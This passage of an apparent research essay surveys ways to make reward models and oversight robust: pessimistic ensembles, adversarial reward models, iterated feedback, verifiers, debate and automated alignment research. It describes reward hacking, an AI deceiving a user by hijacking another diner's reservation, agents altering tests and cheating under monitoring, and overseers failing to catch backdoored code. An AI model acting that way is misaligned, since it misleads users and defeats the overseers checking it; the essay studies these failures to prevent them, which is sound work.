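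The essay's main example is lying. Suppose the training data include many lies, all of which received the minimum reward. In one world-model that fits these data, only lies that people can recognise are punished, while in another all lies are. The first may be more probable, but the adversary selects the second because it gives a lying agent less reward. The agent then tests subtle lies in that world-model and finds that they are punished, even though no person would have caught them. The essay makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

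For this to work, the adversary has to be able to represent and find the model "all lies are punished", and that model has to fit within the leeway. The proof about μ_E indicates how much leeway that takes. Suppose a model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, plus 0.69 nats for each bit of its program. Differences in loss then correspond exactly to ratios of Bayesian weights, and a catastrophe that takes 20 bits to describe adds about 14 nats. Over a million observations, this is 0.000014 nats per observation, which is probably far less than the difference between two ordinary training runs. If the designers instead allow 0.001 nats per observation, the total is 1,000 nats. The adversary could then invent catastrophes that take about 1,400 bits to describe, and the agent might find nothing safe to do.

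The essay suggests limiting this loss of usefulness by being pessimistic about some questions and neutral about others. For example, an agent could be pessimistic about whether it is lying but ignore the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would make the agent much more useful, but designers would have to choose the questions and collect examples of each harm, so this approach gives up some protection against harms they have not thought of. The essay also points out that an agent hampered by too much pessimism fails gracefully, but its developers would then have a reason to reduce the pessimism.

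### The missing diamond

*Safety cases for Pessimism* applies the same idea to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch the room on video. The system may know that a thief has taken the diamond and left the video looking normal. The task is to train a reporter, a second model that reads the system's internal state and reports what the system knows.

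People can label videos by whether the diamond appears to be there, but at least two kinds of reporter fit those labels. A direct translator reports the system's own information about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree whenever the labels are correct, so ordinary training could produce either one, but they disagree after a theft that the video doesn't reveal.

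The pessimistic solution is to keep many reporters that fit the labels and raise the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. A single reporter could have the same effect if it were trained with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is present. It would still report that the diamond is present where the labels require it, but would tend to report a theft wherever the plausible reporters disagree.

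This needs only one of the reporters to be a direct translator, rather than all of them. But a reporter that raises the alarm whenever a bird flies past the camera also fits the labels if no bird appeared in training. If a direct translator takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a human simulator, the designers have to allow at least that much extra complexity, which also lets in a huge number of false-alarm rules. The essay therefore recommends combining pessimism with methods that make human simulators and other bad reporters more complicated, so that less pessimism is needed.

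### An adversarial reward model for language

A simpler version of the adversary already exists for language models. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, first fit a reward model to human comparisons in the usual way. They then use best-of-n to find the outputs that the reward model currently favours, and adjust the model to reduce

average score of the selected outputs − average score of reference outputs + weight × prediction loss on the comparisons

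and repeat. The last term stops the reward model from lowering scores in ways that the comparisons contradict.

Suppose one reward model scores the selected outputs 3 points above the reference and has a total prediction loss of 600, while another scores them 0.5 points above the reference and has a loss of 602. If the loss has a weight of 1, the totals are 603 and 602.5, so the second, more pessimistic model is chosen because its total is lower. If the weight is 2, the totals are 1,203 and 1,204.5, so the first is chosen.

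This method searches for plausible reward models that an ensemble may miss. All five reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensemble favoured long summaries, but another might have fitted the same comparisons almost as well and penalised summaries far longer than any in the data. Changing the random seed may never produce such a model, but adversarial training optimises for one directly.

On the TL;DR summarisation task, Xu and colleagues' adjustment raised the rate at which best-of-n summaries beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. They also used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train a policy on the pessimistic reward. The policy moved far from its starting point but still performed well, generally matching or beating the other methods they tested. Their proof is narrower, showing only that best-of-n with the pessimistic reward does about as well as best-of-n with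 any other reward model, provided that the data cover the outputs the other model would select. The adversary also trains only against best-of-n from a fixed starting policy, so its training doesn't include outputs that only a later, stronger optimiser might find.

### Whether the adversary has to match the policy

The adversary's task is in some ways easier than the policy's. It needs only one plausible world in which a plan ends badly, and the plan can fail there for a different reason than it would in reality. A world-model in which changing test code ends all reward would stop the grid agent from modifying its simulator, even if the adversary had no model of blackouts. An adversary could therefore be much worse than the policy at planning and still protect against many of the policy's plans.

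The adversary cannot be a much weaker predictor, however, because it has to fit the data almost as well as the best available model. It also has to represent the difference between the harmful plan and ordinary behaviour. Suppose the policy learns a way to mislead readers that the adversary's model cannot distinguish from helpful writing. Any world that gives low reward to the misleading text then gives low reward to helpful writing too, and the data rule out such a world.

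Weakness in the adversary is also more dangerous than weakness in the policy. A plan's pessimistic value is its minimum value over all plausible models, so an adversary that finds only some of those models can overestimate it. Suppose a safe plan has a pessimistic value of 0.6 and a harmful plan has one of 0, but the adversary misses the model that gives the harmful plan 0 and scores it 0.7. The policy then chooses the harmful plan. With a strong adversary and a weak policy, the policy might have missed the best safe plan and chosen a slightly worse one. A more capable policy is also more likely to find plans that the adversary overestimates, just as it is more likely to find outputs that a reward model overrates.

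The adversary therefore has to keep up with the policy on the plans the policy finds, so it will probably need more compute as the policy grows stronger. Access to the policy's internal state would help, because the adversary could then use distinctions the policy has already learned, as the reporters in the diamond example do.

*Safety cases for Pessimism* argues that training inside the adversary's world avoids the usual problem of unfamiliar situations, because the agent can try new actions there. This is an advantage only if that world is accurate enough. Cohen and colleagues cite agents that did well in a simulation by exploiting its errors and then achieved little in reality. The real world can also produce observations that the adversary's world never generated, and the agent's training does not determine how it will respond to them.

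### Distance from familiar outputs

An easier approximation is to assume that unfamiliar outcomes are bad and subtract more from the reward as outputs move further from familiar ones. This assumption has some justification. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a large change made without regard to their interests is more likely to harm them than to help.

Penalising distance from familiar replies can counter an error that all the reward models share, and which therefore doesn't show up as disagreement. Suppose every reward model adds one point for each extra hundred words. If familiar replies vary in length with a standard deviation of 50 words, a hundred extra words is two standard deviations. A penalty of 0.6 points per standard deviation takes off 1.2 points and removes the incentive to write longer replies. A penalty of 0.4 takes off only 0.8 points, so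 the score still rises with length without limit.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply this idea to a learned representation. Their reward model first compresses each response into a list of numbers. Training rewards the list for containing information that predicts human preferences and penalises it for containing anything else, a technique called an information bottleneck. The model then calculates the reward from the list. During reinforcement learning, the policy's objective is

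reward − γ × distance from typical responses

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is measured on these lists and adjusted for how much typical responses vary in each direction, so a small shift counts heavily in a direction where they hardly vary. Miao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning within the representation.

They used GPT-4 and a list of common patterns to identify responses that exploited the reward model. Across four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets, those responses were clear outliers in the compressed representation, while normal responses stayed close to the typical ones. The representations of standard reward models did not show this pattern, so distance measured in an arbitrary network cannot replace pessimism.

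The gains came mainly from the new reward model. On one set of prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the full method to an ensemble's minimum in 45.5% of comparisons and the ensemble in 16.7%, with the rest tied. The new reward model did almost as well without the distance penalty, at 44.0% to 17.7%. The penalty mattered more on prompts about harmlessness, where the full method beat the new reward model alone by 39.2% to 16.3%. GPT-4 identified the exploits as well as judging the results. Because it was looking for known kinds of exploit, these experiments do not show whether the method would catch a new kind.

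There is reason to doubt that it would, because the bottleneck is meant to discard whatever does not help to predict preferences in the training data. A harm that nobody foresaw is usually absent from those data, as lava was from the robot's training maps, so a feature that would reveal it does not help with prediction and may be discarded. A harmful response and a harmless one could then have the same representation, and so the same reward and the same distance from typical responses. The penalty works best against outputs that earn a high score by being far from typical responses in the representation, as when a policy exploits a preference for length.

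Cohen and Hutter's agent works from the complete record of its actions and observations, so it discards nothing, but describing a harm in terms of that record may take thousands of bits. A learned representation that includes the right feature could shorten the description to a few bits, so that moderate pessimism would be enough, but if the representation leaves that feature out, no level of pessimism will recover it.

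## Whether new feedback and oversight can keep the set adequate

Designers can add a missing feature or retrain the reward models after seeing how a policy behaves under the current set. The set need not be right in advance, as long as designers find and correct shared errors faster than the policy exploits them. At each stage, coverage has to hold only on the outputs the current policy can reach. If it fails on some of them, someone has to label those outputs before they do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.

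### One round of feedback

A round has five steps:

1. Train a policy to maximise the pessimistic score.
2. Collect some of its new outputs, especially those with the highest scores.
3. Ask people to compare them with other outputs.
4. Refit every reward model on the old and new comparisons together.
5. Train again with the new reward models, and repeat.

Suppose output A has a true reward of 1, and the policy has found output C, which has a true reward of 0 but a minimum score 2 points higher than A's. The reward models then predict that a rater would prefer C 88% of the time, whereas raters who follow the true reward would prefer A about 73% of the time. If the reward models can change C's score without changing the others, refitting them to a hundred comparisons from these raters would put A ahead by about 1 point, with a standard error of about 0.2, and A would win the next round. But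 if the raters overrate C as much as the reward models do, they will choose C in about 88 of the hundred comparisons, and refitting will leave C about 2 points ahead.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines this loop on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Over-optimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but performance gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited what optimisation could achieve. Other ways of starting a round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so correcting the reward models does not necessarily undo what a policy has already learned from them. The results are encouraging about the loop itself, but people can be fooled in ways that a simulated overseer supplying the true preferences cannot.

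### What the loop needs

New feedback can correct a failure only if the overseer is able to recognise it. In the Atari game Breakout, Brown and colleagues could see that a policy that never released the ball was useless, and two labelled demonstrations corrected the ranking. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), a talk on how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, describes a case where the user does not recognise the failure. A user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant, and the system hacks the restaurant's records and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed table and approves, so the new label rewards the hacking.

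Overseers also have to recognise a problem before it causes irreversible harm. A summary that is twice as long as it should be does no damage before a rater reads it. But the coding agent that loosens a power grid's safety thresholds would produce fewer outages and good test results, so the first clear evidence of a problem might be a catastrophic blackout.

Raters can label only a tiny share of what a policy might produce, so corrections have to generalise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against known failures such as deception and flattery. Improvements made against three to five different benchmarks for the same failure carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen, but improvements made against a single benchmark did not.

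Labelling must also keep up with the new errors that further training brings within the policy's reach. Suppose a policy can reach 40 kinds of bad output that every reward model overrates, and each round of labelling corrects ten of them. If further training adds three new kinds per round, none remain after six rounds. If it adds twelve, 52 remain. The AlpacaFarm results resemble the first case. The number is more likely to grow when developers replace the policy with a more capable model, which can reach more kinds of bad output.

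### Choosing which outputs to label

Sending raters only the outputs on which the reward models disagree most saves money on labels but misses errors that the models share. The five reward models' scores for output B ranged from −0.1 to 6.0, while their scores for C all lay between 2.9 and 3.1. Selecting by disagreement would send B to the raters and leave C unlabelled, even though the minimum rule already rejects B and the policy will produce C. Labelling the outputs with the highest pessimistic scores would send C to the raters immediately.

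Disagreement between reward models is still worth investigating, because it can cause good outputs to be rejected. If one model badly underrates an excellent answer, the answer keeps losing under the minimum rule until someone labels it. A pessimistic policy avoids such answers, so it never collects the evidence that would correct their scores. Algorithms designed to learn quickly instead seek out uncertain outputs.

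Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse an algorithm of this kind. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, obtains a comparison and refits the reward model. It then adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose rewards are most uncertain given the data. The next policy maximises this total, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the bound. Their result covers a broad family of distance penalties, including the KL penalty.

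Output B shows how this conflicts with pessimism. It has the lowest score of A, B and C if we subtract one standard deviation from its mean, but the highest, 3.65, if we add one. An exploring policy would therefore try B, learn that it is bad and stop choosing it. Trying B is reasonable if it is a poor answer that one rater has to read, but not if it is an untested change to a power grid.

The bonus does not help expose C. Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much two reward functions in the model class can differ about a pair of responses, relative to how much they differ on past data. If every function in the class makes the same mistake about C, the bonus for C is zero. Their theorem rules this out by assuming that the class contains the true reward. The assumption also holds in their simulations, which use ten possible actions and a reward that is linear in 25 features. Even there,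 following the estimated reward without a bonus was competitive, because the policy already chose its actions partly at random.

Designers can reduce the conflict between exploration and pessimism by using an exploratory policy to produce outputs that only raters see and a pessimistic policy to serve users. This works well for essays and proofs, which people can examine without consequences. It works less well for actions in the world, because testing them in simulation can reveal only the failures that the simulator includes. Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves unfamiliar actions of this kind to its mentor.

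### Retraining on outputs found by adversarial search

Designers can also look for errors on purpose instead of waiting for the policy to find them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model as an adversary against a target reward model. As long as the target scores a response above the average for ordinary responses, the adversary's reward is

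target's score − λ × second reward model's score

with λ between 8 and 12. The adversary therefore learns to write responses that the target rates well and the second model rates very badly. The researchers then pair each one with an ordinary response, label the ordinary response as better and retrain the target. No person has to label anything.

They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the adversarial response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table gives the success rates under three kinds of judge.

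| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Example of an overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Has no punctuation |

People recognised most of these failures easily. As a judge, Llama 405B missed many of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, although part of the gap between it and people may arise because it had to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders. Designers who replace human raters with a model may therefore lose some of the corrections people would have made.

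After two rounds of retraining, with about 1,000 adversarial pairs added each time, the same attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on real preference data with the new reward model kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than when the reward was an ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. Compute use tripled, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

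Bukharin and colleagues also explain why disagreement may be more useful for finding bad examples than as a constant penalty. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the adversary's responses. Penalising disagreement throughout training therefore adds noise to the ranking of ordinary responses, even though large disagreements are a good warning of a bad response.

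The adversary does not help with errors that both reward models share. If both overrate a response by s points, the adversary's reward changes by s − λs. With λ at 10, a shared error of one point lowers that reward by nine points, so training steers the adversary away from outputs like C. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss responses that all the reward models wrongly rate highly. The adversary's evidence comes from another reward model, so it is independent only to the extent that the two models' errors are.

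Even when an attack stops working, stronger attacks may still succeed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that looked fairly robust under a standard attack, but its protection seemed to weaken significantly when the attack searched more deeply and tried more variants.

### When the policy finds new exploits

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested whether corrections carry over to exploits that nobody has found yet. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model fitted to about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but performance on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations,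 peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a creative writing task, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

During a related run, another language model identified 20 habits that the counselling reward model seemed to score highly. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 comparisons in which a reply with none of these habits beat a reply with at least one. They added these to the original data, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. MindEval performance again rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising, and the new policy's habits were mostly different from the old ones.

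Accuracy on test comparisons barely moved, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it was not a useful predictor of what would happen. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) makes the general point that high accuracy on familiar inputs is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones.

This is the clearest evidence against relying on one round of corrections, but it does not show that repeated rounds would fail. The new comparisons used no new human judgements. Each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, which could have reinforced that model's other errors. The experiment also used a single reward model instead of a pessimistic ensemble.

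Correcting errors during training worked better. Every five training steps, a language model reviewed 32 recent responses and could add one new penalty to a list. A second model checked every response against the list, and the policy lost half a point for each habit found. With these penalties, scores still fell slightly from their peaks by the end, from 3.92 to 3.80 on MindEval and from 62.1 to 60.5 on the creative writing benchmark. Without penalties, the creative writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

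The method is much better at finding common habits than rare ones. Each sample contains two responses to each of 16 prompts, and a habit must appear in responses to at least two prompts before the method can penalise it. If a habit occurs at random in 20% of responses, about 99% of samples meet that requirement. If it occurs in 0.1%, the chance that any of the 40 samples in a run meets it is only about 2%. Missing such a rare behaviour could matter if it is a harmful action, though it hardly matters for a verbal habit. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent a behaviour before the policy starts to show it.

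The models that propose and apply the penalties were not trained on the psychologists' judgements, so they can detect habits that the reward model scores highly. But they are still language models, and a persuasive but wrong reply could go unpenalised and also get a high score from the reward model.

### Errors in the human feedback

Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argues that designers should keep a full distribution over possible rewards instead of settling on one estimate. This helps with accidental correlations. If raters liked replies with a few emojis, for example, the data do not determine whether they would like replies full of them, and a good distribution would reflect that uncertainty. But she adds that keeping a distribution does not help when the feedback is systematically wrong.

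Suppose raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, as if the reward of an output y were r*(y) + b(y), where r* is the true reward and b is a mistake they all tend to make. Reward models fitted to their choices then estimate r* + b. A hundred times as many comparisons would make the chance errors about ten times smaller, but b would stay the same. Every reward model in the ensemble would share this error, so no combination of their scores could reveal it.

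Dragan gives several examples of such mistakes. People may prefer an answer that sounds convincing over a correct one because they don't know all the facts. Someone with an addiction may approve of replies that feed it, even if they would rather quit. She also mentions an experiment on tasks with a known reward, where training on human feedback made the policy look better to human evaluators but perform worse.

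Pessimism can help if the uncertainty set also covers raters' mistakes. In the restaurant example, the user may have approved because the outcome was good, or because they did not know how the system obtained the table. If the set contains a reward model based on each explanation, the second gives the stolen reservation a low score, and the minimum rule rejects it. But designers would have to suspect that particular kind of ignorance to include the second model. It may be simpler to show the rater a record of what the system did, which Dragan's user would have needed to object.

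### Exact verifiers

Some tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's impression, such as by comparing an answer with a known result or running a program's tests. Baldo and colleagues note that rewards from such checks allow much longer optimisation than learned preferences do, which is one reason developers have adopted them.

A verifier is valuable in a pessimistic ensemble because its rules do not come from the same comparisons as the reward models, so its errors can be largely independent of theirs. Suppose five reward models all overrate the same 5% of outputs, and the minimum rule gives a very low score to any output that fails the verifier. If the verifier wrongly passes 1% of the overrated outputs, 0.05% of all outputs get past every evaluator. If optimisation finds outputs that also exploit the verifier, so that it passes 20% of the overrated outputs, the share rises to 1%.

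Verifiers therefore need to withstand optimisation too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes their failures as gaps between what a verifier checks and what the task is meant to achieve. A test suite may confirm that a program returns the right results without checking whether the program altered the tests.

The advantage also depends on the check being exact, because an inexact check could give credit to an answer that doesn't contain the correct result. Many systems that developers call verifiers are language models that compare an answer with a reference. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested one on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, a quarter of them written to exploit its weaknesses. In some configurations, it gave undeserved credit to more than a fifth of those adversarial answers.

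Exact checks cover only part of what designers care about. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it can't check whether a counsellor's reply is kind or a policy proposal is wise. In the restaurant booking example, a program could check that no existing reservation had changed, but only if someone had thought to include that check.

### Debate and other AI-assisted oversight

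Where no program can check an output, another AI system might help people judge it. Researchers call this scalable oversight, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes as designing methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. These methods include debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model looks for faults in its own work. An opponent trained to win debates could tell the restaurant user about the displaced reservation. The user would then label the output correctly, and every reward model could learn from that label.

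Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how such oversight changes with the abilities of the two sides. They had language models play four games in which a guard tries to catch or resist an opponent. They then related success in each game to the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. An Elo rating predicts the winner of a contest, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. If the opponent has a 400-point lead in general ability, their estimates of the guard's chance of success are:

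- 51.7% in Debate, where the guard judges two opposing arguments
- 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden roles
- 10.0% in Backdoor Code, where the guard inspects programs for hidden flaws
- 9.4% in Wargames, where the guard tries to contain an AI system in a simulated company

The Debate figure is the least impressive of the four, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time. Encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a hidden flaw that worked.

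These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model helps align a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game, and a guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76% of the time, or 58% together. With three equal steps, the chain succeeds 56% of the time. Without the guard's advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and a two-step chain 6%.

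The games are simple, and the researchers prompted models to act as opponents instead of training them to win. The success rates therefore do not predict how oversight would perform in a real training run. But the rates fell further for stronger opponents, which suggests that the overseer's ability has to keep up with the policy's.

The theoretical results are more hopeful, under their own assumptions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites formal guarantees for debate and an analysis of when debate still works despite obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither side can easily locate. The paper's own method combines cautious action with conformal methods, statistical techniques that use past cases to set thresholds with a known error rate. The standard versions require new cases to resemble past ones, and a new kind of exploit may not.

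AI assistance is only partly independent of the reward models. Unlike a reward model, a debater has an incentive to expose flaws. But the judge, the debaters and the reward models often learn from similar text, and the mistakes of capable language models are becoming more similar. If none of them can detect a flaw, the debate will not reveal it to the rater.

### Automated research on known failures

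AI systems may also speed up the search for corrections. Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including flattery, deception and the exploitation of flawed measures of success. Each team worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it by training a small language model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the results to choose its next attempt.

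For all ten failures, the improvements on unseen benchmarks also appeared in models up to 4.7 times the size. On the seven failures for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so correcting failures could become much faster and cheaper.

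In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. The retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the capability gap was small, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a much weaker system could do the same.

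The evidence from these experiments is only partly independent of the systems under test. Some benchmarks use fixed rules, but others use language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was also both the researcher and the monitor that approved its code, so one blind spot could affect both roles. The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and none of the reported methods came from those runs.

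Speed matters most for failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure has no benchmark, and an error that every reward model shares and nobody has noticed has none. They also expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Each test would then take days instead of minutes, and correction could fall behind capabilities, which are easier to get feedback on. One remedy they suggest for future work is to train a model on the history of earlier systems to predict which new failures the next one will have.
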